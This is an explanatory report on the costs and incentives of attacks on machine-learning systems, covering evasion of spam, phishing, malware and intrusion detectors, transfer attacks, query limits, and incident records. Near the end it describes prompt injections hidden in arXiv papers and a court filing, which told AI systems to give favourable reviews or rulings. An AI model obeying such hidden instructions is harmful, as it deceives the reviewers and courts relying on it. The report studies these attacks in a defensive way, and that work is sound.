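Kaspersky did try gradients in a separate contest on malware. Its team trained a neural network on public data, used gradient steps to decide which features of each malicious file to change, and then built the altered files. The team's own models, including some with a completely different design, rated these files much less suspicious. But five of the six contest models still detected them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change could evade it. The team then trained another model to measure which features mattered most, and designed its own changes to those features.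 The new files evaded enough models for second place, but some no longer behaved like the originals when the organisers ran them, and the team finished sixth. Both methods took skilled work, and the gradient-based one achieved little.

Query counts leave out this kind of work. Apruzzese and colleagues note that the winning phishing team submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team, which used nearly twice as many queries, submitted first. Submission dates don't show how many hours each team worked, but they suggest that an attack with fewer queries doesn't necessarily take less time or effort.

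Research papers rarely measure the human effort either. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers accepted at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured the time people spent. Papers on attacks usually counted queries, and papers on defences counted the loss in performance.

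This makes payoff hard to estimate. An attack that needs 100 queries can cost more than one that needs 10,000 if it takes more expert time, since a query may cost a fraction of a cent and an expert's week may cost thousands of dollars. Computation is easier to price, but adding more of it helps only up to a point. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, testing more candidate changes at each step made the attack on Magika more effective, but beyond a certain number the extra trials added little.

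The same gap makes it hard to tell how much AI agents have changed the calculation. In the 2025 tests on published defences, an agent's attempt cost a few dollars at most, far less than an expert's time. That excludes the researchers' work setting up the task, and most attempts failed. If agents can do the whole job reliably, F could fall from thousands of dollars to a few, and the threshold of 78,000 attempts in the example would almost disappear. Evidence from 2021 and earlier would then be a poor guide, because every optimised attack needed a specialist at that time.

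### When a defence is worth its cost

The owner of a model faces a similar choice. A robust model, one that is hard to fool with adversarial examples, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues asked how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up for robustness.

In their model, A is the accuracy of the ordinary model, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are hostile. Let R be the cost of an error on a hostile input divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The two models cost the company the same when:

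$$(1-p)(1-A) + pR = (1-p+pR)(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the cost of using the ordinary model, which gets some normal inputs wrong and every hostile input wrong. The right side is the cost of using the robust one, which makes errors at the same rate, 1 − A + z, on both kinds of input. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{pRA}{1-p+pR}$$

If all errors cost the same, R is 1 and the formula reduces to z = pA. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate when 1% of inputs are hostile. A company using it can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. On this basis they advise most companies against building one.

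The advice depends on the assumption that all errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If a bank's model approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may repay it or a court may recover some of the money. A fraudster may have moved the money abroad before anyone notices. They say the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and the same formula shows how much that matters for a model with 95% accuracy:

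| Share of hostile inputs | Cost of a hostile error, compared with an ordinary one | Lowest accuracy worth accepting in a robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 86.3% |
| 1% | 100 times | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 94.06% |

If hostile inputs make up 1% of the total and errors on them cost 100 times as much as other errors, the company should prefer the robust model even if it is very inaccurate. If those errors are just as expensive but hostile inputs are a hundred times rarer, the answer is almost the same as in the original example. A company can't use the formula to decide unless it knows how often people attack its model and what a successful attack would cost.

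Magika lost two percentage points of accuracy in the milder test of adversarial training. If all errors did equal harm, that loss would be worth accepting only if more than about 2% of files were hostile. If a missed attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, one hostile file in 5,000 would be enough. Both figures make the defence look better than it is, because the calculation assumes that a robust system makes errors no more often on attacks than on ordinary inputs.

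Raff and colleagues also estimate that robust training requires extra computation of 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training, and companies that frequently retrain their models need it each time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* similarly argues that expensive protection against gradient-based attacks brings little return for network-intrusion detectors, because the most practical attacks on them are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model. In a 2020 survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

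Cheaper measures can make an attack less profitable without changing the model. Requiring a credit card to use a service raises the cost of each attempt. Checks outside the model can lower the chance of the attacker gaining from a wrong output. Raff and colleagues also recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's answers to get an upper estimate of p.

They make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models are built into other companies' products, because a successful attack on any of them could be worth a great deal. Health-care fraud also involves large sums, but Raff and colleagues argue that attacking a hospital's models currently takes a lot of effort for little gain, and criminals already have ransomware.

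The break-even formula treats p as fixed, but attackers compare targets before choosing one. A bank may see few attacks on its fraud model only because stealing passwords is easier. If the bank makes passwords harder to steal, some of those criminals will turn to the model, and p will rise even though the model and the methods for attacking it haven't changed. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen as companies improve their ordinary security, and advise them to include robustness in their long-term plans even where it doesn't pay today.

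## Access: what an attacker can see, change and try again

A model that a fraudster can't reach is a poor target, even if it would be worth millions to them. Researchers usually describe access as either white-box or black-box, but they use the terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose black-box attacker has no data for training a substitute model, and another whose black-box attacker is much better off because they already have trained models for the same task. A clearer description divides access into four parts: knowledge of the model, control over the input, the number of tries, and feedback.

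### The four parts of access

An attacker without the model's parameters has to estimate the gradient, and the simplest way is to change one feature at a time and see how the model's score f changes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here h is a small change, and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. For an image with 784 pixels, one step of an attack takes 785 queries and ten steps take 7,850. More efficient methods need fewer queries, and a white-box attacker needs none.

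Full knowledge of a system still doesn't guarantee an attacker quick success. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, could see all the code and models, but found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt.

Control over the input varies just as much. An attacker who uploads a picture to an online image service can set every pixel, but one who wants to fool a camera has to make an object or project an image, which costs more and works less reliably. Evtimov and colleagues found that such objects fooled the model in some video frames but not others.

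The number of features an attacker can change also matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports tests of about 2,200 small models that classify network traffic, in which the attacker could change every feature. Attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features rose from 30 to 123, because the attacker could spread a change across more of them and alter each one less.

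More tries help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. If each try has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a trick that works 2% of the time, that chance is about 10% after five tries and 87% after 100.

Feedback lets the attacker improve from one try to the next. The most useful kind is a confidence score. With only a yes or no, the attacker can start with one blocked input and one accepted input and repeatedly test the midpoint, halving the gap each time. Ten answers locate the decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. If each answer takes a day, an attack with ten steps takes ten days.

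An attacker who can't see the model's answers can't use them to improve the attack, but may still profit from it. Even when the owner of a filter hides those answers, the results of the attack may still be visible. For example, a phisher who sends 100 versions of a message and receives one password also learns that at least one version got past the filter.

### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry how much access outsiders had to their systems. They ran the anonymous survey from April to July 2023, recruited people through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, and asked each person to answer for a single project. About half had models in production. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as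 ChatGPT, so it gives little information about chat assistants, which anyone can query.

| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Nobody outside has access |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| Inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave no access to any of the four parts, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing outsiders the result. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, the two things a white-box evasion attack needs. The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because some people skipped questions.

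Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often too generous to attackers. They compared their answers with 11 papers on black-box evasion:

| Number of queries | Papers whose attack needed this many | Respondents whose system allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
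| No limit | 0 | 15.5% |

Most of the papers use query counts in the range that companies reported least often as their limit, apart from the very highest limits. But a company with no limit also allows 1,000 queries, so an attack that needs 1,000 could run against about 24% of these systems. Reducing the requirement to 100 queries would add only about five percentage points. Reducing it to a handful could add another 16, so attack researchers would gain most from methods that need very few queries.

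Poisoning research is based on a similar assumption about data. In 13 of the 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might change it. Most of the others who answered used less public data or much more. These figures probably overstate the danger, because one attacker is unlikely to control all of a company's public data.

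The survey found no relationship between the access a company gave and its size or its staff's knowledge of AI security. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may matter more. This would help explain why some industries are attacked first, since a social network has to accept posts from strangers and a factory's quality-control system doesn't. However, they didn't compare industries to test this. Their respondents were volunteers, mostly from companies in Europe and North America, who reported only the kinds of access they knew about. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6%, but that doesn't account for who chose to take part.

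### When a transfer attack can replace queries

An attacker who can't query a system can try a transfer attack, which reuses an input that fooled a different model. The invented spam filter from earlier computed 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the attacker got an email through by moving it from (0.6, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.8). Suppose another company's filter computes 4x₁ − 3x₂. The same change moves that score from 0.3 to −0.4, so the email gets through there too. The weights differ but have the same signs, so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ still reduces the score.

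Suppose a third company trained its filter on spam padded with innocent words, and the filter learned to treat ordinary wording as slightly suspicious. It computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.2. The change lowers the score only from 0.3 to 0.1, and the filter still blocks the email. Reducing x₁ lowers the score, but raising x₂ now cancels part of that reduction.

An attack is more likely to transfer when the attacker and the target start with the same public model. The attacker may be able to download that model and use it to compute the attack. Among Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, or trained them further on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Developers of medical-imaging systems often use a few standard architectures. Magika's open release was an extreme case because the public model was identical to the one in Gmail.

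An attacker who doesn't know how the target model was built has a harder task. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describe trying to test models run by large technology companies and getting stuck on how to train a substitute. They didn't know what data the companies had used, how many examples of each class it contained, or how the models' layers were arranged (their architecture). The substitute can match the target or not on each of these three points, which gives eight possible scenarios.

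To compare the scenarios, the researchers trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, used four balances between the two classes, and trained three architectures. They then ran almost 13,000 tests with seven computed attacks and six simple changes, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square.

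The computed attacks worked much better when the two architectures matched, and mostly failed when they didn't. One method designed to transfer did best, with a nearly perfect success rate in four of the eight scenarios on the task of telling men from women. Attacks transferred poorly when the target was almost perfect at its task, as it was at telling bicycles from motorcycles. When the classes were unbalanced, pictures from the rarer class were easier to disguise.

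Simple changes were weaker overall than computed attacks, but beat them in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task. Most of these wins came when the substitute model and the target had different architectures. A simple change doesn't depend on having the right substitute model, so an attacker who knows little about the target has less reason to compute an attack.

Alecci and colleagues used architectures from 2012 to 2015, so their success rates are no guide to current models. But small differences between models still mattered in the 2025 tests of Magika, where attacks computed on one version of the model mostly failed on another that differed only in its random starting point.

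Retraining can have a similar effect. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) computed attacks on three models that detect malicious network traffic. The attacks greatly reduced accuracy on the day the researchers computed them. After one day's retraining on newer data, all three models were more than 90% accurate on the same kind of attack, although the retraining included no adversarial examples. But these were small models, tested over three days of traffic from a 2018 dataset. The result doesn't show how well attacks transfer between large vision or language models, or what would happen if the attacker also updated their model every day.

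### How Facebook limits feedback

Facebook has to accept messages from the public, so it can't protect its spam filters by keeping outsiders away from them. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe a detector with four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks that depend on volume, including attempts to learn about a model by sending it many queries. Deep neural networks are most useful in the last layer, which few messages or other events reach. A spammer trying to estimate that layer's gradient would first have to get thousands of similar messages past the earlier layers.

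The result is also hard to interpret. Facebook's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer who loses an account on Thursday can't easily tell whether the cause was Monday's wording, the link or the number of recipients. They may not know that a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system "invisible" to attackers.

Facebook was already hiding its responses from attackers in 2011. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes defences that checked 25 billion actions a day. A suspected phisher could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims couldn't. The phisher might therefore keep sending messages that nobody received instead of changing the attack. They could check by messaging a second account of their own, but that might help Facebook connect the two accounts.

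Stein and colleagues also preferred to judge messages by features that were hard for attackers to change. When phishers began adding punctuation and images to get past text filters, Facebook looked at the internet addresses the messages came from. The phishers still had complete control over the wording, but that was no longer enough to avoid detection, so they had to send the messages through networks of hijacked computers.

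These accounts come at least partly from Facebook's own staff, who have an interest in describing the system as effective. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions get past the detector and that these take huge effort, but a small portion can still be a lot of spam on a network with billions of users.

### What a limit on tries costs the attacker

Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries and a service locks each account after five tries. The attacker needs 10,000 / 5 = 2,000 accounts. The table below uses a made-up price of $2 per account and a 0.1% chance that the service flags each account as suspicious, independently of the others.

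| Queries needed | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Chance that the service flags at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $2 | 0.1% |
| 320 | 64 | $128 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | $400 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | $4,000 | 86% |

The second row uses the number of queries that the winners of the 2021 phishing contest used. A method that needs 10,000 queries might be practical without a limit, but here it needs about 31 times as many as the winners' method and is very likely to attract attention.

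An attacker loses little if the service closes only one flagged account, but faces a greater risk because the accounts have so much in common. The attacker probably opened them at about the same time, and they send nearly identical inputs because each query differs only slightly from an earlier one. According to @Scale's *Spam Fighting 2016* (2016), the programme of an industry event, one malicious user may create thousands of fake accounts that each look legitimate on first inspection. Facebook (2016) called clustering, which groups similar accounts, images or text, a powerful way to detect abuse. A service that recognises the group could lock all 2,000 accounts before the attack is finished.

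A service can also make accounts more expensive. Facebook (2015) described making developer accounts scarce and requiring extra verification, on the grounds that spammers abandon campaigns that don't pay. At $20 per account, the attack would cost $40,000. In the earlier example, the optimised phishing attack earned 25 cents more per attempt than the crude one, so an attacker would need 160,000 more attempts before an extra $40,000 in preparation made it the better choice. If the attacker had to repeat the search for every victim, each attempt would cost an extra $40,000, which almost no ordinary fraud would justify.

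The attacker can use fewer accounts by taking longer. If each lock lasts only a day, 20 accounts can send 100 queries a day and finish in 100 days. But if the owner retrains the model every 30 days and retraining makes the earlier answers useless, the attacker needs at least 67 accounts to finish in time.

Stein and colleagues report that attackers created parallel fake accounts to get around Facebook's limits on individual accounts. Lockouts work best where a new account is hard to get and honest users rarely need more than five tries, but they don't stop a transfer attack that works the first time.

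### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches the traffic on an organisation's network and alerts its security staff to possible attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that computed evasion attacks on these systems remain impractical because outsiders have poor access of almost every kind. The organisation may have built its own model, and even a commercial product can be set up in many ways. The alerts go to the security staff, so the attacker sees neither the model's score nor its decision.

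The attacker also has limited control over the input. They can change the packets they send, the small units of data that cross a network, but the model usually uses features calculated from a whole connection. Some of these features depend on the target's replies, such as how many bytes it sends back. Others constrain each other, so an attacker can't, for example, make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The destination won't accept a packet with a false length in its header, and changing a packet's contents may stop the attack from working.

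Some studies avoid these problems by assuming that the attacker can control and query the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy object that someone with that much control doesn't need gradients and could simply try changes until one worked.

Other researchers have proposed attacks that need less access. elShehaby and Matrawy review three of them and find each partly practical:

- In 2024, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets from an infected computer inside the network. This takes no knowledge of the model and no feedback, but the padding can make the traffic easier to detect.
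- In 2025, Ennaji and colleagues used indirect signs, such as response times and processor use, to infer how the detector was reacting. These signs also vary with ordinary network load, and collecting them takes time, during which someone may notice the intruder.
- In 2023, Debicha and colleagues trained substitute models on traffic recorded from infected machines and used transfer attacks. They assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which is far more than an intruder is likely to collect.

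elShehaby and Matrawy concede that all three could be dangerous. Their strongest objections concern attacks that need a good copy of the model or a steady supply of answers. Random padding needs neither, and an intruder who already controls a computer inside the network can try it for almost nothing. The only sign of whether it helped may be that the computer stays connected, and that could also mean the security staff are still watching.

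## Auditability: whether a manipulation is noticed, proved and recorded

Fooling a model doesn't end the attacker's risk, because someone may discover the wrong output weeks later and work out who caused it. Auditability is how readily people can recognise a wrong output as wrong and trace it to a manipulation. It depends on four questions:

1. Does anyone check the output against a known truth, and how soon?
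2. Would a person who looked at the input see the change?
3. Does the owner keep the original input?
4. Can anyone prove intent and punish it?

### What makes a manipulation easy to trace

People notice some errors without looking for them. A recipient usually sees spam that got through a filter the same day, but a lender may learn that its model approved a fraudulent loan only when the payments stop. If that takes 90 days and the fraudster makes ten applications a day, the lender receives 900 applications before payments on the first loan stop. Other outputs have no agreed correct answer to check against. Honest reviewers can disagree about whether a research paper deserves publication, and doctors can disagree about a diagnosis.

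A company can pay to have a random sample of outputs checked for manipulation, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends. If it checks n outputs and finds no manipulation, it can be 95% confident that the share of hostile inputs is below about 3/n. A sample of 1,000 therefore gives an upper limit of 0.3%, and a limit of 0.01% requires a sample of about 30,000. This assumes that the checkers recognise every manipulation they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

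People checking inputs will miss changes they can't see, such as a few altered bytes in an attachment. Raff and colleagues suggest looking at the customer as well as the input. For example, a user of a translation service might appear to live in France but send text in many pairs of languages, none of which includes French. Each request looks normal, but the pattern suggests that the user may have another purpose.

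If the owner has deleted the input, an investigator has only a wrong answer, which looks like any other error. Documents often survive because people need them later, but a camera may overwrite its footage within days. For training data, Raff and colleagues propose a cryptographic signature, a code computed from each item and its label with a secret key. If someone later alters either one, the code no longer matches. The signature doesn't help if the attacker altered the item before the owner signed it.

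Intent is often the hardest part to prove, since an honest input can look suspicious. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are hostile, and that a check catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 hostile inputs and 99 honest ones, so a severe sanction needs better evidence than an automatic flag. Raff and colleagues add that the law offers some recourse against attacks on machine learning but leaves questions of liability unclear.

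### How the chance of getting caught deters attackers

In the payoff formula, the attacker's expected loss from detection is dS, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the sanction. If an attempt is worth $500 on average and the sanction is $100,000, a 0.5% chance of getting caught cancels the gain, because 0.005 × $100,000 = $500.

A chance of 0.5% might come about as follows, with invented figures for each step:

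| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| Someone checks the output | 10% |
| The checker recognises a manipulation | 50% |
| The original input still exists | 50% |
| Investigators identify the attacker and prove intent | 20% |
| All four | 0.5% |

If the owner kept every input, the chance of getting caught would double to 1%, and the attacker would lose $500 per attempt on average. Checking twice as many outputs would have the same effect. But if any of the four chances is zero, the attacker never gets caught, so even an enormous sanction has no deterrent effect.

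Repetition makes detection more likely. An attacker who makes 200 attempts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of detection, has a 63% chance of being detected at least once. After a detection, investigators can search older inputs for the same trick if the system's owner has kept them.

The calculation applies only to attackers whom a court or an employer can punish. For a fraudster in a country that won't cooperate, S may be close to zero. Detection still helps the owner close accounts and repair the model, but the fraudster loses little beyond the campaign.

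### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in papers on arXiv, a public website for research that may not have been peer reviewed. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, which human readers wouldn't notice but a language model would read. This is prompt injection, aimed at reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot and ask for an assessment. *Publish to Perish* (2025) notes that people had already mentioned the idea on social media.

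Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found. Ten contained a short command to write a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave detailed instructions, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts were almost identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another.

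The same search found no cases on four other preprint sites, and a Google Scholar search found none in published papers. Lin calls the count a lower bound. An author could include the prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before making the paper public, and outsiders can't search the files that conferences receive. The search found the 18 papers because their authors had left the prompts in the public versions.

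Nobody has shown that any of the 18 prompts affected a real review, so they belong at level three of the evidence scale, where someone with a real aim tries to fool a deployed system. They could have worked, since Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden prompts changed nothing when the user explicitly asked for criticism. An author can't know what a reviewer will ask the model, and couldn't tell from a favourable review whether the prompt had helped.

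Intent was hard to prove, even with the white text as evidence. One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, but another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a genuine trap would not benefit the author. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper. He still classes the practice as "questionable" rather than as misconduct, since some authors may have copied the text without thinking.

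Lin describes no penalty from any journal or conference. Their rules on AI were already inconsistent. Of the 100 leading medical journals, 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. A ban may make the manipulation harder to discover, because a reviewer who reported a chatbot behaving oddly would have to admit to using one.

Publishers could find most hidden text automatically. Software can extract the text from a file, read the text from an image of the page, and compare the two. Words that appear only in the extracted text are invisible to readers. Lin also suggests that journals hide their own harmless instruction in each paper, such as one telling an AI model to replace some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. A review containing those letters would show that the reviewer used AI.

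### Hidden text in a court filing

In August 2026, a similar trick led to a penalty. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), which summarises a Security Affairs report, says that a man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a court document in white three-point type. They told any AI that processed the document to agree with him and ensure a particular outcome. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file documents electronically. SC Media calls the case probably the first documented prompt injection against a US court, and the first sanction for one.

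A court is much better placed than a conference to punish someone for this. It keeps the filing and knows who submitted it, and the opposing party is likely to read it closely. The judge could also impose a sanction without showing that an AI had read the text or that the text had influenced a ruling. This case also belongs at level three.

The sanction was mild. If losing electronic filing costs a litigant, say, $500 in time and postage, even certain detection would reduce the expected gain by only $500. A favourable ruling can be worth far more, so the next litigant may fear publicity or the judge's anger more than the penalty.

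### Why recorded attacks can mislead

Poor auditability attracts attackers because it lowers the chance of getting caught, but it also keeps their attacks out of the records. An industry that looks like an early target may simply be one that notices attacks and reports them. Two invented industries show how large the effect can be:

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
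| Share that someone notices | 50% | 1% |
| Share of noticed attacks that someone reports | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded attacks | 100 | 10 |

Industry B suffers ten times as many attacks as Industry A but has a tenth as many on record, so ranking the two by recorded attacks would put them in the wrong order.

### Incident databases

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database. Researchers searched it in 2022 and found no gradient-based attacks, but that result is now old. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of incidents, and the current version of its table lists more than 1,500 entries for this database as of July 2026.

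Adding more entries doesn't correct the selection bias in these databases. Bieringer and colleagues note that most of them rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations involved. An attack that a company discovers and quietly fixes will therefore be missing, while one that makes a good news story is likely to be included. The researchers expect this to change as laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting compulsory. However, their definition of an AI security incident requires harm, so a database that used it would leave out failed attempts.

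Many entries involve no attacker, because the databases also cover biased or careless uses of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that the AI Incident Database labels some incidents "deliberate or expected". That label doesn't isolate attacks either, because it can also apply when a company expects its own product to cause harm.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue concentrates on attacks against AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, counted 42 that November, and EC-Council (2026), which trains security staff, counted 57 in August 2026. But the table by Bieringer and colleagues has only 31 for July 2026. Cunningham (2026), a programme manager at MITRE, describes a project that added case studies and techniques to the catalogue, so part of the growth reflects the editors'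 work, and the higher counts don't necessarily mean that attacks became more common.

None of these totals separates research tests from real attacks, although both companies' guides call the case studies "real-world". Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the techniques in ATLAS by the evidence for them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades can't be used to count the real attacks among the case studies, because a single real incident makes a technique "realized", however many research tests also used it.

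The plan for such a catalogue included research tests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, proposed that researchers register any new attack they publish with MITRE, so that security staff could find academic and criminal methods in one place. Including both suits defenders, who want to know what is possible, but it makes the catalogue a poor measure of crime.

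### Raff and colleagues' eight cases

For a breakdown by type, the most useful source is Raff and colleagues' review of supposedly real-world attacks. Their notes on the eight cases, most of which came from ATLAS, divide them as follows:

| Case | Type |
|---|---|
| Copying a machine-translation model | Academic test |
| A printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition | Academic test |
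| A sound that fools a system for recognising speakers | Academic test |
| Harmless-looking text that gets malware past Cylance's antivirus product | Disclosed to the company as a vulnerability |
| A copied spam filter used to evade Proofpoint's | Disclosed to the company as a vulnerability |
| Exposed code and training data from a face-recognition service | Disclosed to the company as a vulnerability |
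| Deepfakes that passed face checks in a Chinese government tax system | In the wild |
| Microsoft's Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | In the wild |

Only two of the eight cases occurred in the wild. One was the dispute between Google and Microsoft, in which Raff and colleagues say neither side needed machine learning. Microsoft also denied copying the results in the way Google described. The other was the tax fraud, which reached level five but didn't require computing a gradient. Criminals used stolen photos to impersonate people and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

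Two in eight is not an estimate for ATLAS as a whole. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages, and added well-known academic papers that described their attacks as practical. Both choices reduce the share of real attacks. The catalogue has also grown since 2023.

### Surveys of people who run models

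Surveys can reach attacks that never make the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions told a different story:

| What the person described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An evasion attack | 3 |
| A poisoning attack | 2 |
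| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five relevant replies are uncertain. Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, users spammed a job-search system to find the best strategy. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other described in detail how employees who labelled training data worked slowly or sabotaged the labels because they feared that automation would replace them.

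The survey's 24 reported circumventions also leave out some attempts. In answer to a different question, one respondent described users who posted varied comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then shared the results with others. This is an attempt at black-box evasion of a filter in real use.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between an organisation's industry and whether it reported a circumvention. This is weak evidence that industry makes no difference, because they tested only health care, with 18 people, and IT security, with 15. Whether an organisation reported a circumvention was, however, related to the number of security measures it had. They treat the attacks as a reason for adopting the measures, but the measures could also lead to more reports, since a company with good monitoring will discover attacks that others overlook.

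Many companies may not know what to look for. In the 2020 interviews, only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. An engineer who has never heard of such an attack will probably record one as an ordinary error.

The larger 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers considered them uninformative and left them out of the analysis. The researchers suggest that outsiders' limited access to models may help explain why so few incidents are known. But without usable answers about detection, their data can't be used to distinguish companies that nobody attacked from companies that didn't notice an attack.

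A company could measure its own detection rate by planting manipulated inputs. If it plants 200 and its staff find 10, they notice about 5%. If they also found 30 real attacks in the same period, the total number of real attacks may be about 600. The estimate depends on the planted inputs being as hard to spot as the real ones, which the company can't confirm.

Companies' own records can also reveal attacks that public databases miss. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined were among about 9,000 uncertain cases from one company's detector in July 2022. Most of these cases were unlike anything in the training data, but a small sample of the rest contained the simple tricks described earlier. The pages were available for study only because the company sent uncertain cases to human analysts. A well-optimised attack would produce pages that the detector classified as harmless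 with high confidence, so they would not have been among the cases sent to analysts.

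## Filters for spam, phishing, malware and banned images

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning models that people attacked for profit. A blocked message earns nothing, so a spammer's income depends on the filter. If a spammer sends a million emails, the filter lets 1% through, and one delivered email in 10,000 leads to a $50 sale, the mailing earns $50. A trick that gets 10% through raises that to $500.

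Spammers also have unusually good access to the filters. Anyone can send an email and choose every word of it. A spammer can open an account with the provider they want to attack, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Recipients recognise most spam quickly but can rarely identify the sender, so the spammer has little to fear when a message is recognised as spam. Recipients' complaints leave a record, which is one reason researchers know more about attacks on filters than about attacks on most other models.

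### Good-word attacks on spam filters

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. For a message containing the words w₁ to wₙ, the filter computes the odds that it is spam:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(w_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid \text{ordinary})}$$

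The method is naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, regardless of the words around it. In a good-word attack, the spammer exploits this by adding words that are typical of ordinary mail. The figures below are invented:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of ordinary mail containing it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 20% | 1% | × 20 |
| claim | 10% | 2% | × 5 |
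| meeting | 1% | 10% | × 0.1 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | × 0.2 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | × 0.2 |

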